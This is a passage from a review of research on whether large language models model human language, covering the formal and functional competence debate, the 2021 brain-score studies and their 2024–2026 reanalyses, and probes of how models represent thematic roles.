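Mahowald and colleagues traced many of these weaknesses to how the models are trained. Learning to predict the next word teaches a model what is plausible, and false statements are often plausible. People also seldom write down what everyone knows, so text is a poor source of common sense. They left open the possibility that models could acquire functional competence, because language carries so much information about the world that a model might, in principle, learn much of it from text.

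They did expect that a model which uses language as people do would need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence. Engineers could build these in, for example by having an LLM translate a question into code and pass it to a program that does the reasoning. Grand had helped develop a method of this kind. Separate mechanisms could also emerge during training if the network's design encourages different parts to specialise. The authors left open which approach was more promising, and they conceded that a system without separate mechanisms could in theory behave the same way.

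The verdict on reasoning describes the models of 2023 and is now out of date. By late 2026, the strongest models had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Developers achieved this largely by adding to word prediction. They trained models further on problems with checkable answers, let them write out long chains of intermediate steps and gave them other programs to use. This supports the paper's view that predicting words would not be enough. It is much weaker evidence on whether models use separate mechanisms for grammar and logic, because a model can reason well either way. Researchers have to look inside the models to find out, as the paper recommended.

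### What the models are models of

The favourable half of the verdict has also drawn criticism. Mahowald and colleagues want linguists to treat LLMs as candidate models of how people process language. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, argue that LLMs alone tell us very little about how people acquire language or how it evolved. They say LLMs produce something that looks like human language, but through a different process. Children learn by interacting with other people in a world they can see and touch, whereas LLMs learn from vastly more text and little else.

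Mahowald and colleagues reply to the point about quantity. The model that scored 86% on BLiMP came from the BabyLM challenge, a competition that limits training to 10 or 100 million words, roughly what a ten-year-old may have heard. So learning a lot of grammar doesn't require an unrealistic amount of text. Their reply doesn't cover how children learn, and they list the lack of rich, interactive experience among their open questions. They also cite studies in which a model's internal activity predicts activity in the language network as evidence that models and brains work in similar ways. Blank's laboratory has since questioned how much such predictions mean.

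He had already written about the underlying problem on his own in "What are large language models supposed to model?", a short article published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2023. Mahowald and colleagues cite it among the arguments for bringing LLMs into research on human language.

Critics have based objections on the different meanings of "model". In a later article, Mahowald and Richard Futrell, another of Blank's co-authors, described language models as "model systems". Resnik responded in *Are language models models?*, using three levels of explanation that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed: what problem a system solves, what steps and representations it uses, and what physical parts carry them out. He argues that the description is clearly false at the level of physical parts, poorly motivated at the level of steps and representations, and problematic even at the level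 of the problem being solved. In his view, LLMs are good candidates for tools, but calling them cognitive models feeds the hype about them.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026) wrote their reply to the 25 commentators, including Resnik, as a conversation between a theoretical linguist called Norm and a computational one called Claudette. They reject what they call the "String Statistics Strawman", the idea that a system can't be linguistically competent because it learns statistics from strings of words. The success of LLMs at grammar makes that idea hard to defend, but a system could be fully competent and still work quite differently from a person.

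Progress in AI may widen the difference between LLMs and people. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that mainstream LLMs are becoming less useful for studying how people predict words as they read. Mahowald and colleagues had already noted that LLMs are better than people at guessing the next word. When a model easily predicts a word that few readers expected, its predictions are a poor guide to where those readers will slow down.

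## Testing language models against brains and human readers, 2021 to 2026

### The brain scores of 2021

In 2021 Blank was the second author of *The neural architecture of language*, a study that seemed to show that language models and the brain's language network work in similar ways. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, including Kanwisher, Tenenbaum and Fedorenko, compared 43 models with brain recordings from people who were reading or listening. The models ranged from word embeddings such as GloVe to transformers, the type of network that most LLMs use.

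The recordings came from three earlier experiments. In the first, people in an fMRI scanner read short passages one sentence at a time. In the second, five people with electrodes on their brains read 52 unconnected sentences. The third, Blank's own work from 2014, supplied fMRI recordings of five people listening to eight stories. The researchers used only recordings from the parts of each brain that the localizer had identified as language areas.

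The researchers gave each model the same text as the participants and recorded the activity of its internal units as a long list of numbers for each sentence. Using part of the data, they found the weighted sum of those numbers that best matched the activity in each voxel. They then applied the same weights to sentences they had held back and measured how well the predicted activity correlated with the real activity. Because brain recordings are noisy, even a perfect model would fall well short of a correlation of 1. To calculate the model's brain score, they therefore divided its correlation by an estimate of the highest correlation each dataset allowed.

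GPT2-XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI with about 1.5 billion parameters, did best overall. It scored close to 100% on the passages and the unconnected sentences, and 32% on Blank's stories. However, the ceilings were low. The ceiling for the passages was a correlation of 0.32, so even a model that reached it would leave about 90% of the variation in the recordings unexplained.

Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44). They also tended to be better at predicting how long 180 other people spent reading each word of a set of stories (0.67). Skill at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took these results as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction, as an efficient way to extract meaning.

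Models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text, also did surprisingly well. Untrained GPT2-XL averaged about 51% across the three datasets. The researchers suggested that the design of transformers might resemble the brain's even before training. They compared the design to what evolution provides and training to what a child learns.

### How shuffling the data raised the scores

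At UCLA, Blank helped to take this evidence apart. He and Jonathan Kao were the senior authors of a reanalysis of the same three datasets by Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* They wanted to know which information inside GPT2-XL produced its high scores, and they concentrated on the passages, as the 2021 study had done. They also used a different formula for the brain score:

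brain score = 1 − (model's error ÷ error from always guessing the average)

The error is the average squared difference between predicted and actual activity, and the guess is the average activity in the training data. If guessing gives an error of 10 and the model gives an error of 9.7, the score is 0.03, so the model explains 3% of the variation. A model that does no better than guessing scores 0.

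The first problem was that the 2021 study used shuffled splits, which assign sentences to the training set or the test set regardless of which passage they come from. Suppose the first, third and fourth sentences of a passage go into the training set and the second goes into the test set. The scans of neighbouring sentences are only eight seconds apart, and brain activity at nearby moments tends to be similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. If the participant was unusually alert during that passage, a voxel's activity for the four sentences might be 1.2, 1.3, 1.1 and 1.2, against an overall average of 0. A model that can only identify the second sentence as belonging with the other three can predict about 1.2 and look very accurate without representing anything the sentence means.

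Contiguous splits avoid this by keeping each passage whole. All four sentences go into the test set together, so the model can succeed only by using what it learned from other passages.

To find out how much the shuffling mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a model with no linguistic content. They gave each of the 384 sentences in the first passage experiment a list of 384 numbers, with a 1 in that sentence's place and 0 everywhere else. They then blurred each 1 into the places of neighbouring sentences from the same passage. The resulting lists are similar for sentences close together in a passage and unrelated for sentences from different passages.

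With shuffled splits, this model predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. The team then combined the two models to see what GPT2-XL added. The model without language accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in the first passage experiment and 62.7% in the second. Some of this overlap may reflect language, since sentences in the same passage share a topic, but shuffled splits can't show how much.

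Shuffling also changed which of GPT2-XL's 48 successive layers looked most like the brain. The early and late layers scored best with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored best with contiguous ones. A researcher trying to match stages of the model to stages of comprehension could therefore have reached opposite conclusions from the same recordings.

#### What was left after the correction

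With contiguous splits, each sentence's length and position in the passage accounted for 98.4% of what untrained GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 100% in the second. The network encodes both before any training. It attaches a code for position to every word, and its first layer tends to turn random inputs into numbers with a positive average, so longer sentences get larger totals when researchers add up the numbers for all their words. The untrained model's scores are therefore not evidence that transformers have a brain-like design.

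Training added some explanatory power, but little of it required understanding words in context. Trained GPT2-XL scored 0.032 and 0.037 in the two experiments. Length, position and a fixed embedding for each word scored 0.025 and 0.040, so these simple features did better than GPT2-XL in the second experiment. Together they accounted for 81% and 90% of what GPT2-XL explained. Adding information about the intended sense of each word and about sentence structure raised those figures to 90% and 98%.

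On Blank's stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance with contiguous splits.

### Which of the 2021 findings held up

The 2024 reanalysis looked closely at a few models, so it left open whether the comparisons across many models would hold. The same group, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, tested this in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, published in *Nature Communications* in April 2026. They ran 45 models, including 36 from the 2021 study, with contiguous splits and a form of regression less prone to fitting noise.

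Three of the 2021 findings did not hold up. Models like GPT2-XL, which see only the words before the current one, no longer beat models that see the words on both sides. The models that scored well on one dataset were no longer the ones that scored well on another. Most importantly for the claim about the brain, models that were better at predicting the next word no longer had higher brain scores, except when the comparison included simple word embeddings. Embeddings are poor at both, so they can create a correlation even if there is none among the other models. One finding held up: models that take context into account scored higher than word embeddings on all three datasets.

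Part of the earlier advantage for models like GPT2-XL came from a seemingly minor choice about how to represent a whole sentence. An LLM produces a list of numbers for every word or part of a word, but the passage recordings have only one measurement per sentence, so researchers have to reduce the lists to one. The 2021 study used the list for the final full stop. With that method, models that use only earlier words did significantly better than models that use words on both sides in 51% of comparisons, even under contiguous splits. When Hadidi and colleagues averaged or added up the lists for the whole sentence, the figure fell below 10%.

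The table shows how much of GPT2-XL's success simple models could account for. These models use position and the number of words, and for the passages they also use GloVe embeddings.

| Recordings | GPT2-XL's score in 2021 | Share due to the model without language (shuffled splits) | Share due to simple features (contiguous splits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, fMRI | Close to 100% | Over 80% | Over 85% |
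| Unconnected sentences, electrodes | Close to 100% | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| Blank's stories, fMRI | 32% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The last figure for the stories means little, because GPT2-XL explained almost nothing there once the splits were contiguous. The figures for position can also be interpreted in more than one way. In the electrode recordings, activity at many sites rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of a sentence. A feature that only counts words rises too, so position can account for a model's score even if the brain activity behind it reflects meaning. The results do show that we cannot tell from these recordings whether an LLM is predicting meaning or position.

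The two reanalyses also remove one argument for the idea that the brain predicts words, but they don't refute the idea. Blank and Shain's 2020 evidence for prediction in the language network came from how the network responds to more and less predictable words, and did not depend on LLM brain scores. Neither reanalysis covered the reading times.

### How far the criticism reaches

Samuel Nastase (2025) published a long review of the paper's preprint in *Open reviews* in June 2025. Nastase has worked with Uri Hasson, whose method of comparing listeners Blank had used in his story experiments. Nastase called the paper "unequivocally correct" about certain errors, but feared that readers would take it as a verdict on all research that compares LLMs with brains.

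He checked a selection of papers by other groups and found that they had used contiguous splits or tested their models on entirely new material. Some had also found the relation that disappeared in the reanalysis, in which models that predict words better also predict brain activity better. Caucheteux and King reported it with fMRI from about 100 people, and Antonello and Huth found it in a few people who had each listened to five hours of stories. The three datasets from 2021 had between five and ten participants each, and in two of them people read passages or sentences with little of the richness of a real story, which gives an LLM less chance to show an advantage.

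Nastase also questioned the use of the localizer, because it selects voxels that respond strongly to sentences in general. A brain score depends on how a voxel's activity varies from sentence to sentence, and a voxel that responds strongly to every sentence leaves little variation for a model to predict. Other laboratories have found voxels outside the language regions that LLMs predict well. Hadidi and colleagues list this among their limitations, though they cite evidence that the language regions respond differently to different sentences.

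The published paper is more careful than the preprint, which was titled *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* and referred to "many impactful yet unreliable findings". It limits its conclusions to the three datasets. It reviews 28 studies that used other recordings and finds shuffled splits in only one. It describes the wider evidence on word prediction and brain scores as mixed but leaning positive.

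Even a solid correlation would not show why a model matches the brain. Antonello and Huth proposed that by learning to predict words, a model learns features of language that are useful for many purposes. Such a model could match the brain well even if the brain were doing something other than prediction.

Other recent findings are mixed. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, examined three other datasets and found no case in which a model passed all of a series of strict tests. Many results looked positive until Jia compared them with controls such as shifting the model's activity in time. But because a model had to pass every test and few recordings were complete enough for all of them, this is weak evidence that similarities between models and brains are absent.

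Schrimpf and Greta Tuckute, who both co-wrote the 2021 paper, have continued to report similarities. *From Language to Cognition* (2025), which they wrote with others, followed models of eight sizes through training. As the models learned, their match with the language network tracked their knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than their world knowledge and reasoning. The distinction between formal and functional competence would predict this result, provided the scores measure what they are supposed to.

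### Who did what to whom

A brain score comes from one regression on all of a model's numbers for a sentence, so it does not show what those numbers represent. Blank's laboratory has also examined the numbers directly, looking for thematic roles, a basic part of meaning. In "the tiger punched the panther", the tiger is the agent, which acts, and the panther is the patient, which is acted on. "The panther was punched by the tiger" has a different structure but the same roles.

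In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning to predict words is enough to make a model represent thematic roles. Many critics who deny that LLMs understand language point to failures of logic or common sense, but in people those abilities are separate from language. The study focused on thematic roles because working them out relies heavily on the brain's language network.

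The team wrote 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and made four variations of each.

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Same roles | The attorney rescued the writer | The author was saved by the lawyer |
| Reversed roles | The author saved the lawyer | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

Either person could save the other, so only the grammar shows who saves whom. The researchers fed the sentences to BERT, GPT2-Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon, and measured how similar each model's internal numbers for a variation were to those for the original. They also recruited 120 people and excluded three for missing answers. Each person rated the similarity of four of the pairs, mixed with five unrelated pairs to disguise the study's purpose.

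In all four models, "The author saved the lawyer" was closer to the original than "The author was saved by the lawyer", but people judged the opposite. They rated the sentence with reversed roles as no more similar to the original than the sentence whose words, roles and structure had all changed.

This comparison is not entirely even, because people judging how similar two sentences are probably think about their meaning, while a model's internal numbers also have to carry the word order and grammar it needs to predict text. Thematic roles might be present in a small part of those numbers and have little effect on the sentences' overall similarity.

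The second experiment looked for such a part. It used 1,200 sentences in 12 structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". This variety prevented shortcuts such as checking for the word "by". The researchers trained a simple classifier on ten of the structures to decide whether two sentences had the same roles, then tested it on the other two, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

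The classifier mostly scored below 60% when it used the models' internal units. The best layer, in GPT2-Small, reached about 63%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures the researchers held out. A general representation of who did what should produce more consistent accuracy across structures.

By contrast, many of BERT's 144 attention heads carried information about thematic roles. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that determine how much the representation of one word draws on each of the others. With the best head, the classifier reached 79% accuracy, and did almost as well however much the two structures differed. In that head, the verb drew more on the agent than on the patient, usually regardless of their positions in the sentence. About 70% of people rated pairs with the same roles as more similar than pairs with reversed roles. That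 figure reflects what people noticed when judging similarity, and they might have done better if asked directly who gave the milk.

Predicting words can teach a model to extract thematic roles, but the roles have little influence on its overall representation of a sentence. Researchers usually compute brain scores from a model's internal units, not its attention heads, so a high score is poor evidence that the model represents who did what as people do.

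Denning and colleagues tested attention heads only in BERT, because the method needs a model that processes each word using both earlier and later words. They also used classifiers that detect only simple, linear patterns. The models are now old, and even the largest was small, with 8 billion parameters. The team left out models trained on human feedback because those models can learn things about what people want that they could not learn from text alone. Larger models did no better within the range tested, but the results cannot show how current LLMs represent a sentence. They also do not show that the four models would have failed if asked who saved whom. The researchers avoided such questions because a wrong answer might mean only that the model did not understand the question.

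### The Colorado talk

Blank presented this experiment and two others together in a talk at the University of Colorado Boulder on 4 February 2026. According to CU Boulder's *Computational neuroscientist Idan Blank to speak to joint LingCircle/Boulder NLP Seminar*, he would ask whether LLMs truly understand the language they process. He has also given a talk in UCLA's communication department, listed as *Understanding ‘Understanding’ in Large Language Models*.

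In 2024, McGee and Blank studied whether word meaning affects how LLMs work out the structure of a sentence, as it can in people, or whether some stages of their syntactic processing are unaffected by meaning. According to Denning and colleagues, the study found that meaning does influence the attention mechanisms that identify grammatical relations. In this respect the models resemble people, and Blank had also found little separation between syntax and word meaning in the brain.

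The remaining study, by McGee and colleagues in 2025, examined whether models that process both images and text take account of a picture's contents when judging how someone refers to an object. If a table holds a red cup and a blue cup, "the cup" is ambiguous and "the red cup" is specific enough. If there is only one cup, the word "red" is unnecessary. A model therefore has to relate the words to the scene to judge which description is best.

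In the talk, Blank used the three studies to divide "understanding" into parts that he could test separately with methods from research on people. CU Boulder describes the results as a mix of similarities and differences between how humans and machines process language.
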